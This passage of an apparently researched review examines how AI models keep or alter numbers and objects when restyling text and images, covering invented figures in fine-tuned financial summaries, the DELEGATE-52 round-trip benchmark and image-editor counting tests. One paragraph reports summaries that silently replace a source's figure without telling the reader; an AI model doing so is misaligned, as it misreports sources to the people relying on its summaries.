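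The editors could add figures, so these results are weak evidence of how reliably a person would preserve numbers if asked only to change the style. They do suggest that someone can replace much of a text's wording and leave nearly all its numbers unchanged.

### Invented figures in financial summaries

Low retention isn't necessarily a fault in a summary, because summaries are supposed to leave things out. But neither a summary nor a restyled text should contain invented figures, so evidence about those is more relevant to restyling than evidence about omitted ones.

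In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing and another on 3,500 examples, including 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each version then summarised 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from American companies' annual reports.

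A program searched the summaries for invented amounts of money. It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those by the version trained on financial writing, and 90.8% of those by the version with the additional training. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the detailed counts add up to 218 of 240, or 90.8%.)

The program sometimes flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly. But half the source texts contained no absolute amounts, so the model must have added any sum of money in those summaries. The table shows the percentage of summaries flagged in each half.

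| Version of the model | No amounts in the source | Amounts in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The cleaner half of the data doesn't support Li and Liu's conclusion that practice with calculations made the model invent more. The rate of invention there fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The overall increase comes entirely from the other half, where the program could count copying as invention. The effect of training on financial writing is much too large for that error to explain.

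Many of the invented amounts were stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries by the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those by the other version. In one source, a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, and no amounts of money were given. The original model kept the 142%, but the version trained on financial writing left it out and reported growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and an operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

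That version had apparently learned that financial summaries contain such figures, much as the clinical rewrites described earlier gained numeric ages. These rates come from one small model with narrow training, so they don't apply to chatbots in general. Before that training, the model invented an amount in only one of 120 cases. But a company could cause the same problem by fine-tuning a model on its own reports to teach it the house style.

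A model may also replace a figure that looks wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a separate category for summaries that do this without telling the reader. In one of its examples, the source claims that 2 + 2 = 5, and the summary says a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4. The summary corrects the arithmetic but misreports the source.

### Requests to polish, simplify or change the tone

Retelling a text in a different voice can remove a numeral without removing the fact it states. *Same Illness, Different Voice* built its test cases by having a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices, one clinician's and two patients'. The clinician's version stated a numeric age in 99.9% of cases, but the patients' versions did so in only 51% and 52%. The patients often gave their age in words or indirectly. Three doctors each read 300 retellings, and none reported a missing or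 altered fact.

An exact comparison would count many of those ages as lost, and most of these would be false alarms if the doctors were right. However, the doctors saw only retellings that had passed a check by another model. The researchers regenerated any that failed, so the doctors' result doesn't measure how often the first attempt lost something. An indirect age can also be less useful than a number. The gap in diagnostic accuracy between the clinician's voice and the patients' voices grew by 2.1 percentage points when a patient's version lacked a numeric age.

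Added content was harder to count. Three language models looked for clinically relevant additions in the clinician's versions and found at least one in 23%, 38% and 61% of them. All three checked the same texts, so the differences come from their judgments about what counts as a relevant addition. A program that looks for new numerals would at least give the same answer every time.

How many figures should survive simplification depends on the instructions. The prompt in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) tells a model to remove confidence intervals and similar statistics from medical text but keep the numbers of studies and participants, so a model that follows it perfectly will have low numeral retention. A prompt in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) for adapting text to readers with intellectual disabilities forbids changing "2000" people to "many people". In law,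 losing a single figure can be serious. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which is about whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, gives a missing maximum coverage amount as an example of an omission.

Error rates exist for simplified medical texts, but they cover mistakes of every kind, so they would include a badly explained word as well as a wrong tumour size. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, combined 13 of them and estimated that 7.2% of simplified reports contained inaccurate, missing or fabricated information. The raw rate was lower, at 353 of 7,774 reports (4.5%), presumably because the estimate gave extra weight to smaller studies with more errors. Two studies looked for clinically significant errors, and their combined rate was 0.9%. Only 17 of the 38 studies assessed errors.

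In finance, *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) comes close to testing this directly. A language model rewrote passages from earnings calls in a more confident or more cautious tone. The researchers then asked a model to judge whether the new version had the same numbers and structure as the original and a clearly different tone. Because one question covers all three, a negative answer doesn't show whether a figure is wrong, missing or new. The cautious version also went beyond restyling, because its prompt told the model to emphasise risks and mention problems such as regulatory pressure.

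Some experiments use everyday restyling requests but don't measure whether figures change. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) includes the prompt "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." It then uses a language model to judge the writer's feelings, such as how angry they are. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), the requests include correcting a claim's grammar and making its tone more cautious. Human annotators agreed that such rewriting seldom changed the meaning, but they disagreed about which claims had changed. They would have disagreed much less about whether a figure had changed, for example from 12.5% to 15%.

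*CaTS-Bench* contains some indirect evidence from a true restyling task. Three older models (GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and Llama 90B) rephrased a set of reference captions, with instructions to change the style completely and keep every number. *CaTS-Bench* then scored other models' captions against both the original and the rephrased references to test whether the wording of a reference affects the scores.

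One of those scores depends only on the numbers in the two texts, excluding dates. It should have stayed the same if the rephrased captions contained the same numbers, but it fell from 0.49 to between 0.41 and 0.45 for Qwen-VL's captions, depending on which model rephrased them, and rose from 0.66 to between 0.67 and 0.68 for GPT-4o's. Some numbers must have been changed, dropped, added or written in a form that the program read differently, such as words instead of digits. The scores don't show which of these happened or how many numbers were affected.

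## What happens to figures over repeated edits

The owner of the flat might ask for a warmer description, then a shorter one, then one that suits a different website, pasting in the latest version each time. If the first rewrite changes 74 m² to 47 m², every later rewrite starts from 47 m². Someone who compares each version only with the one before it has a single chance to notice the error, so it is safer to compare every version with the original.

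Few experiments repeat a pure change of style. The closest evidence comes from texts that models translated or reorganised and then tried to restore.

### Translating a story back and forth

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections, covering books, film scripts and BBC news.

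In one test, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 the compensation went to a small car.

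The number 50,000 appears in every version that Mohamed and colleagues print, but its meaning changes. The exact value becomes an upper limit, pounds become dollars, and the price of a car becomes first a fine and then a payment. A search for numerals would miss these changes. Repeated paraphrase can also make a tentative claim sound certain without changing any digits.

The amount of distortion depended on the language. A stronger model estimated what share of the facts in each version the original text supported. For Llama on news stories, this share fell about four times as steeply when the text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced the distortion. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

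### The round-trip method

Translating a text back into its original language makes it easy to check, because a perfect result would match the source. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues applied the same idea to office work in a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. Each test is a round trip, meaning an edit followed by its inverse. For a charity's accounts, it works like this:

1. The model receives the ledger, s, with an instruction to split it into a separate file for each category of expense.
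2. In a new session, the model receives those files with an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. The result is ŝ.
3. A program parses s and ŝ into structured records.
4. A second program compares the records and gives a similarity score, sim(s, ŝ), between 0 and 1.

A perfect model scores 1, and nobody has to write a correct answer or grade the intermediate files. Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the model has no information about whether it is doing the forward edit or the inverse.

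Each field has its own parser. The recipe parser ignores ingredient order and harmless unit changes. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips count for 20%. A slightly lower score could therefore mean a wrong quantity or a missing tip. To make sure the scores were sensitive enough, Laban and colleagues deleted parts of documents. Removing K of a document's N parts had to lower the score to 1 − K/N or less.

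A model that ignored both instructions and returned its input would score 1 under this method. Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to check 12,409 steps for this problem. It classified the models as having attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, and only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much survived 20 edits

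DELEGATE-52 contains 310 test sets from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set has real documents totaling 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related files that the model should ignore. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten round trips, each made up of an edit and its reversal, with each of the 20 edits starting from the result of the last.

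The table gives the average score, as a percentage, for seven of the models. The last column projects how much of the content would remain if every round trip had removed the same share as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Projection for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
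| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, finished with at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

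Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test with documents from five fields, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. After a single round trip, the gap was only about 7 points.

### Why the losses did not simply multiply

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. If it had kept 96.8% of the remainder each time, the final score would have been

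0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

but it was 80.9%, which works out at about 97.9% per round trip. There are at least three possible reasons.

The benchmark has 2,125 edits for its 310 sets, about seven per set, so in an average set the model starts repeating edits at the eighth round trip. Gemini's losses fit this well. Its score after six round trips was 83.9%, close to the projected 82.3%, but in the last three round trips it lost only 1.2%, 0.4% and then 0% of its remaining score.

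Laban and colleagues also tested repetition directly, with one set from each of 50 fields. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1% after repeating the same round trip ten times, compared with 66.9% after working through different edits. The two scores had been almost equal after the first round trip. They may have diverged because each kind of edit damages particular parts of a document. If a model drops the tips from a recipe when it converts the recipe to a table, it has no tips left to drop the second time.

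Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip of the main experiment but only 3.2% of what was left in the fifth, when hardly any edits had been repeated.

Averaging over different documents could produce this pattern. Suppose that 84% of documents never lose anything and the other 16% lose a fifth of their remaining content in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten it is

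0.84 + 0.16 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

because the fragile documents have little left to lose and the others are still intact. The real differences between documents are less extreme, but Python code and earnings statements clearly don't lose content at the same rate.

Scores sometimes went up. Gemini's drops total 22.2 points on average per run of ten round trips, but it finished only 19.1 points down, so it must have regained about 3 points. A later edit may have repaired some damage by luck, or made a badly formatted file readable to the parser again.

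The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes, but it suggests that one round trip is a poor basis for predicting ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after the first and almost 16 points apart after the tenth. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips, the decline slowed but continued, and GPT 5.4 finished with 58.7%.

### Rare large failures

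The averages fell smoothly, but most of the loss came from large drops in individual documents. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model.

Only 38% of Gemini's runs included a critical failure. These failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points in each run that had any. All its smaller drops together lowered the score by an average of 3 points per run. So most documents were still in fairly good condition after 20 edits, while a minority lost around half their content.

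This affects estimates like the earlier one for a document with 40 figures, which assumed that errors were independent. If errors come in clusters, the same average error rate affects fewer documents, but each of those has many wrong figures. Checking a few figures is then more likely to catch the problem in an affected document than if the same errors were spread evenly. Checking after every edit also makes sense, because a document can stay intact for several rounds and then lose a third of its content in one.

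The type of damage depended on the model. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, they accounted for only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from items that were still there but wrong. A reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but has to check the entries to find a wrong one.

### How much of the damage concerned numbers

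Laban and colleagues sorted a collection of failures under 11 labels, including "mathematical error", but published only the totals for two broad groups, deletion (35%) and corruption (65%). Errors in figures could fall under several labels, since an invented price could count as a hallucination and a missing one as lost content. The share of figures that were wrong could therefore be much lower or higher than the 25% average loss.

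Single round trips by GPT 5.2 provide some indirect evidence. Documents with a larger share of words containing digits scored slightly higher, by 0.16 standard deviations. Those with more ordinary prose scored 0.26 standard deviations lower, and those with many repeated phrases scored higher by about the same amount.

Models did better on number-heavy files, but this doesn't show that numbers are safer than words. Such files are often tables or lists, and their regular layout may explain the better results. Earnings statements also contain many figures, yet they were among the fields where models did worse. The better results may not apply to a property advert or patient leaflet, which is mostly prose with a few numbers in it.

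Someone could settle the question by rerunning the parsers and scoring the quantities separately. The recipe parser already extracts them, so it would be easy to count how many of the original amounts are still correct after each round trip.

### Judging the same documents without a parser

Writing 52 parsers takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure of similarity could replace them. They compared the parsers' scores on 9,851 of the restored documents with scores from measures of shared text, measures of similar meaning, and two language models acting as judges.

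GPT 5.4 as a judge came closest to the parsers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But some of these documents were so short or so long that they would have scored low on any measure. Among those within 20% of the original length, the correlation was only 0.47. Squaring it gives 0.22, which is the basis for Laban and colleagues' statement that general methods capture at most 25% of the variance in the parsers' scores. Two simple measures of shared text had correlations of about 0.40 on the same documents.

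The methods also made different mistakes. Measures of shared text penalised harmless changes of wording or layout, while the model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The judges' mistake is more dangerous for someone who wants to know whether a price is correct.

These correlations assume that the parser's score is correct, but parser errors may explain some of the disagreements. Laban and colleagues fixed parsers that had rejected correct documents, but acknowledge that some errors probably remain. For a changed quantity, such as 800 g of butter instead of 200 g, however, the parser applies a clear rule, while the judge has to detect the difference among thousands of other words.

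### Why restyling might be easier or harder

DELEGATE-52 deliberately leaves out the kind of request that this owner or hospital would make. Each edit in the benchmark has to be precise enough to reverse, and "Improve the writing style" is not, because many originals could have led to the same polished text. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the sections, the model is instructed to record that information in a separate file.

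Many of these edits are harder than restyling, since a model can make the tone warmer without moving or changing any figures. To split a ledger, it has to put every entry in the right file and later put them all back in order. To convert the amounts to euros, it has to change every figure and then recover the originals.

The results for GPT 5.2 partly support this objection. Edits that involved splitting and merging scored lower, and those with local changes to text scored higher, but the correlations were tiny (−0.08 and +0.07). The number of different operations seems to matter more. Edits with one operation averaged 94.0%, and those with five averaged 82.6%.

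But restyling usually affects nearly every sentence, and models preserved prose less well than any other kind of material. A loss of 25% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for 20 changes of style. Based on the evidence, I would expect a lower rate of loss, since no figure has to move, but nobody has measured it.

The benchmark includes a few style changes for pictures. In a small test with six photographs, nine image models followed instructions such as redrawing a scene in Van Gogh's style, then tried to restore the original. The best model scored 63% after one round trip and about 30% after ten. These scores compare colours, pixels and local structure, so they would fall even if every object in the scene were still in place. They can't be compared with the scores for text.

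### Better tools and newer models

The models in the main experiment wrote out every changed file in full, so Laban and colleagues also gave four of them basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python code. Final scores were an average of 6 points lower with the tools, though GPT 5.4 fell only from 71.5% to 68.3%.

In the Hacker News thread on Laban and colleagues' paper, the software developer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding assistants usually have commands that replace or insert specific text without changing the rest of the file. The experiment gave the models no such command, although they could have written Python code to do the same thing. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 did so for 10%.

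Laban gave VentureBeat a similar explanation. He said that models can't yet write reliable programs for so many kinds of file, and that when they fail "they resort to reading and rewriting entire files". He recommends narrow tools for each field, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to the wider debate, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human supervision. It says that the researchers' simple tools don't represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage by checking their own work. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. The note narrows what the 25% applies to, but it gives no measurements for commercial systems, so it doesn't show how much better they are.

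A small experiment in *Reifying Research Logic* compared two ways of revising workflows for the study of syntax, and its results support the case for targeted changes.

The system in *Reifying Research Logic* (2026) revised workflows by changing only the affected steps, averaging 3.6 operations per revision, and succeeded in all 36 trials. Regenerating the whole workflow was less reliable. A program can leave parts of a workflow untouched because its steps are separate, whereas a change of tone affects the whole text.

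An agent that saves a whole file can also restore an old figure. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that changes a paper's title while a co-author revises another section. The agent then saves the full text it read earlier, which overwrites the revision. If the co-author had just corrected 15% to 12.5%, the 15% would return, and a comparison with the version the agent read would not reveal the error. *RevGuard* proposes a contract that sets in advance which parts of a document the agent may change.

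Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished with 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, with 71.5%. Laban expects models to reach near-perfect scores soon if this improvement continues. The 25% loss describes the best models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

Later benchmarks suggest that long sequences of edits remain harder than single ones. *DocOps* (July 2026) found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of a document over many steps and preserve its structure. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word files, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to make several edits to one document. It uses synthetic documents and tests precise Word operations, so a high score wouldn't guarantee that a system would keep a price intact through 20 changes of tone.

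## Whether image editors keep the number and position of objects

Anyone checking a restyled photograph of a room has to count the windows in both versions and see whether they have moved, because the photograph contains no numerals to compare.

### Style edits of scenes with known counts

The most direct evidence comes from *IMAGHarmony* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HarmonyBench, a test set of 2,000 image-instruction pairs. A program counted the objects in each source image, and people verified the counts. Some instructions call for a change of style, such as making the whole picture look cyberpunk. Others call for a new background or a different kind of object, such as turning six tigers into six lions. All of these edits should preserve the number and layout of the objects, but only the style edits are restyling in the strict sense.

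Both scores come from an object detector, YOLO-World, which draws a box around each object it finds in an edited picture. Count accuracy is the percentage of pictures with the right number of objects. Average precision measures how well the boxes line up with the original layout. The table gives both scores for style edits, except in the last two columns, which cover all three kinds of edit because Shen and colleagues don't split the results for crowded scenes by type.

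| Editor | Count accuracy, style edits | Position score, style edits | Count accuracy, 1–3 objects | Count accuracy, more than 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 30.6 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 27.6 |
| SEED-X | 39.2 | 26.3 | 68.3 | 22.9 |
| LEDITS++ | 77.9 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 63.9 |
| Any-Edit | 85.9 | 81.4 | 89.4 | 79.1 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 89.1 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 74.9 |
| MagicBrush | 90.8 | 76.7 | 89.1 | 78.3 |
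| IMAGHarmony | 91.4 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 89.2 |

The four best editors produced the wrong number of objects in 9% to 14% of style edits. Crowded scenes were harder for every editor except IMAGHarmony, which Shen and colleagues designed for this task. MagicBrush's error rate rose from 10.9% with one to three objects to 21.7% with more than nine.

That is a smaller increase than independent errors would produce. If each object independently had the same chance of going wrong, an error rate of 10.9% for pictures with two objects would imply about 44% for pictures with ten. Many of the errors therefore probably have little to do with the number of objects. The editor may have spoiled the whole picture, or the detector may have miscounted.

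Detector errors are a particular concern for style edits. YOLO-World agreed with human annotations more than 95% of the time on a held-out subset, so the 0.6-point gap between MagicBrush and IMAGHarmony means little. Detectors also tend to do worse on artistic images. *ExDet* (2026) shows a detector missing objects in oil paintings, watercolours and cartoons. The method in *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) beat earlier methods on artistic images, but its average precision was only 58.3% on clip art and 51.9% on comics. Some objects counted as lost when a street is restyled as cyberpunk may therefore still be in the image.

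Other errors make the editors look better than they are. Some of the example outputs in Shen and colleagues' paper are practically identical to the source. In a style edit, an untouched picture gets a perfect score on both measures because it has the right number of objects in the right places. It would presumably fail if the task were to turn tigers into lions, because the detector would find no lions. MagicBrush's count accuracy was 90.8% for style changes and 70.3% for object changes, and edits that it never made could explain part of the gap. HarmonyBench has a separate score for image quality and fit to the instruction, but untouched pictures are still included in the count accuracy.

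IMAGHarmony also has an advantage over the other editors because it receives the number of objects in words, such as "six dogs". It combines this text with features of the source image and feeds the result into an existing image generator at its lowest-resolution stage, where the broad layout forms. From 100 random patterns of starting noise, Shen and colleagues kept five that tended to give correct counts. For each edit, the program develops all five for a few steps, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) picks the one to finish.

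Count accuracy seems to depend mostly on the text. When Shen and colleagues improved only how the source image's features enter the generator, the position score rose from 21.7 to 56.9, but count accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 48.6%. Adding the component that uses the text raised count accuracy to 84.6%. Someone therefore has to count the objects before the edit, and a wrong count would presumably cause errors in the edited image.

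Tan, Li and Liu (2025), in *Instruction Guided Multi Object Image Editing with Quantity and Layout Consistency*, tested the same task on a smaller collection, QL-Dataset, which has 100 images, ten for each number of objects from one to ten, and five instructions per image. The paper describes instructions to add or remove objects, but it reports results only for changes of object and background. There are no style edits. Count accuracy for the six editors was 75% to 92% when only the background changed and 44% to 76% when the objects changed. Restyling a room falls somewhere between these two kinds of edit, since the sofa should look different but remain a sofa.

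Tan and colleagues count an object as correct only if its box also overlaps the original box sufficiently. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside either box)

and it must exceed 0.5. This allows a lot of movement. If a window slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which stays above 0.5 until the window has moved a third of its width. A window that grows to almost twice its height also passes. A buyer would probably object to both.

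### Following each object through an edit

An editor can also reach the right total by deleting one object and painting in another. Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) check for this in *ABACUS* by tracing what happened to each object. They gave seven editors 10,944 instructions for 3,845 photographs. Each instruction was to add, remove or change a stated number of objects, from 1 to 15, and leave the rest of the scene alone. The prompt for additions explicitly prohibited altering, moving or removing existing objects.

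This is object editing, so most of the score concerns changes that a restyling request would never ask for. The relevant part is what happened to the objects that should have stayed. For an instruction to add chairs, the check works as follows:

1. A segmentation model outlines the chairs in both pictures. Existing annotations of the source photograph help to find any that it misses.
2. A program pairs the outlines one to one, choosing the combination with the best total score for overlap, size and shape. This lets it recognise a chair that has shifted slightly.
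3. The program erases the paired chairs from the edited picture, which leaves only the possible new ones.
4. Two detectors examine each remaining outline, and the program counts a new chair if both find one there. For doubtful cases, 6.4% of objects, a vision-language model answers whether the object is a chair.
5. Any chair in the source without a partner counts as removed or overwritten.

Let K be the number of chairs requested, d the number of new ones found, N the number in the source and R the number of those that disappeared. Count fidelity (CF) and conservation of existing objects (OC) are

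CF = 2 min(d, K) / (d + K)

OC = 1 − R/N

Scene consistency (SC) covers the background. It combines a measure of movement, a = e^(−m), where m is the average apparent shift, with a measure b of similarity in colour, light and texture:

SC = 2ab / (a + b)

The score for the edit is the product:

Score = CF × SC × OC

Suppose a dining room has four chairs and the user asks for two more. The editor paints three new chairs and overwrites one of the originals. The room now has the requested six chairs, so the edit would pass a simple count. But CF is 4/5 = 0.8 and OC is 3/4 = 0.75. If SC is 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54.

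For additions, the conservation term is the share of the original objects that survived. For removals and changes, it instead penalises objects that appear during a removal and objects that the editor changes in the wrong place. The table therefore gives the term twice, once for all edits and once for additions alone, averaged over the three difficulty levels and weighted by their size.

| Editor | CF | SC | OC, all edits | OC, additions only | Overall score | Exact number achieved |
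|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 41% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 38% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 21% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 19% |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 13% |
| BAGEL | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 9% |

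When it added new objects, even Seedream 4.0 removed or overwrote an average of 28% of the existing objects of the same kind. That share rose from 22% in the easiest scenes to 37% in the hardest. Every edit has equal weight in these averages, so losing the only chair in one picture counts as much as losing all ten in another.

Some of these losses may be matching errors, but most probably aren't, because human annotators agreed with 97% of the verdicts on conservation.

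The 28% isn't an estimate for restyling. Fitting two more chairs around a table may require moving the others, which changing to a Scandinavian look does not. But restyling repaints every object, while an addition can leave most of the picture unchanged. The better results for style edits on HarmonyBench suggest that restyling is safer, although the photographs, editors and measures all differ. The ABACUS results do show that telling these editors to leave existing objects alone did not reliably prevent changes to those objects.

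All seven editors date from 2025. Lassoued and colleagues ran the commercial ones in June and August 2026, when newer models were already available. The confidence intervals for the three commercial editors overlap, so their order could be due to chance.

### The editor that does nothing

Lassoued and colleagues multiply count fidelity, scene consistency and conservation because a plain average would give a high score to an editor that returns the photograph unchanged. That editor adds nothing, so its count fidelity is 0, but its scene consistency and conservation are perfect, and the three average 0.667. Seedream 4.0, the best of the real editors, averages barely more, at 0.684. When the terms are multiplied, the unchanged photograph scores 0 and Seedream scores 0.31.

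Scoring restyling this way would require replacing count fidelity with evidence that the style changed. The scene-consistency term would also have to change, because it penalises the new colours and textures that the owner asked for.

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It scores a style edit by how closely a model associates the new picture with a phrase naming the style. The score doesn't depend on the source image, so a convincing cyberpunk picture of a different street could do as well as a faithful edit. A useful score would multiply style match by similarity to the source, so that neither a well-styled picture of a different scene nor an unedited photograph could pass.

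### What is known about newer editors

Most tests of 2026 editors don't measure how often a restyled picture keeps every object. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) includes GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0, but its edits test reasoning. *MIEScore* (2026) found GPT-Image-2, Nano-Banana-Pro and Wan2.7-Image the most stable and good at preserving important attributes, but it tests edits that draw on several source images. In *PaintBench* (2026), which tests precise edits to computer-generated pictures, a large number of objects still lowered performance substantially.

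The closest comparison for the owner's living room is in *Roomify* (2026), which describes a system that restyles real rooms for virtual reality. With GPT-Image-1, a rectangular table became round, an upright picture frame became horizontal and a chair turned to face another way. Nano Banana Pro made far fewer of these changes. These are selected examples, so we can't estimate an error rate from them, but they suggest that newer editors keep shapes better. Counting objects would not reveal these errors, since the room still has one table, one frame and one chair.

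Changing the weather in a street scene is another kind of restyling, and developers of self-driving cars need the vehicles to stay where they are. *WeatherCity* (2026) reports that existing editors could produce the right weather, but they warped vehicles, invented structures and drew lane markings wrongly. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) uses the overlap between bounding boxes to check the geometry of 120 driving scenes after the weather is changed to fog, rain or snow, or the time to midnight.

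Image editors have quickly improved at following instructions about number. In Ma and colleagues' test, MagicBrush, from 2023, got 31% of such edits right, and Qwen-Image, from 2025, got 65%. But when an edit had two to five rounds and every round had to succeed, Qwen-Image got only 11.5% right. GPT-4V, an older vision-language model, did the counting, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

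### Who can count the objects

Researchers often use a model to check whether an edit kept the same objects. *HP-Edit* (2026) instructs the model that grades style transfers to check that all the objects are still there and none have been added. *Mixture of Style Experts for Diverse Image Stylization* (2026) filters its training pictures with a similar question about the number of people.

Lassoued and colleagues tested how well this works by having people count objects in 600 pictures edited by Seedream 4.0. They compared those counts with the counts from ABACUS, from a vision-language model (Qwen3.6-27B) and from a single detector (Grounding-DINO). The table shows how often each method's count exactly matched the people's count.

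| Counter | Easy scenes | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACUS | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Vision-language model | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Single detector | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Two people counting independently agreed on 92% of the pictures and 85% of the hard ones. ABACUS was therefore about ten points below what a second person would achieve.

The vision-language model was also a less reliable judge when the editing was worse, which is when checking matters most. Its agreement with people fell from 0.54 on Seedream's pictures to 0.37 on BAGEL's, while ABACUS's stayed between 0.79 and 0.83.

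The single detector's 0.28 is hard to reconcile with the agreement of over 95% that Shen and colleagues report for YOLO-World, but both the detectors and the pictures differ. Many of the HarmonyBench scenes have one prominent group of objects, such as six dogs, while ABACUS uses cluttered everyday photographs. A detector's accuracy on one collection is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so an estate agent would need to test it on photographs of rooms.

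Combining several tools helps. Replacing the two detectors in ABACUS with one lowered its agreement from 0.82 to 0.71, and removing the one-to-one matching lowered it to 0.36. Removing the vision-language model that settles doubtful cases lowered it only to 0.79. *NumBench* (2026), which tests how well models generate a requested number of objects, also uses several detectors. Replacing them with any single detector shifted its overall score by at least 0.10.

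Stronger vision-language models count small groups fairly well. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photographs. Asked for just a number, they were exactly right for 59% to 92% of pictures with 2 to 10 objects, but for only 11% to 52% of those with 8 to 80. Letting the models put a numbered tag on each object rarely improved their answers, but it showed that their errors in crowded scenes were mostly skipped objects. *HoloCount* (2026) likewise found that models often scored above 85% on simple counting but consistently undercounted dense scenes.

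Counting accuracy also depends on the kind of object. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models count two to six objects or parts in computer-generated pictures. GPT-5.5 gave the right number for 94% of the countable traffic light pictures but only 60% of the countable clover leaf pictures, where it tended to count too many leaflets. Claude Opus 4.7 got 74% and 57% right, respectively. When two people both considered a picture countable, they gave the same number 98% of the time.

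A detector's average score can hide its mistakes. In Li and colleagues' test, one detector's overall score for phones, chairs and traffic lights was within five points of the human score. But it was too strict on phones and chairs and far too lenient on traffic lights, and its results on individual pictures agreed with people's judgments barely more often than chance. An agency can't rely on such a detector to check whether a particular advert shows the right number of windows.

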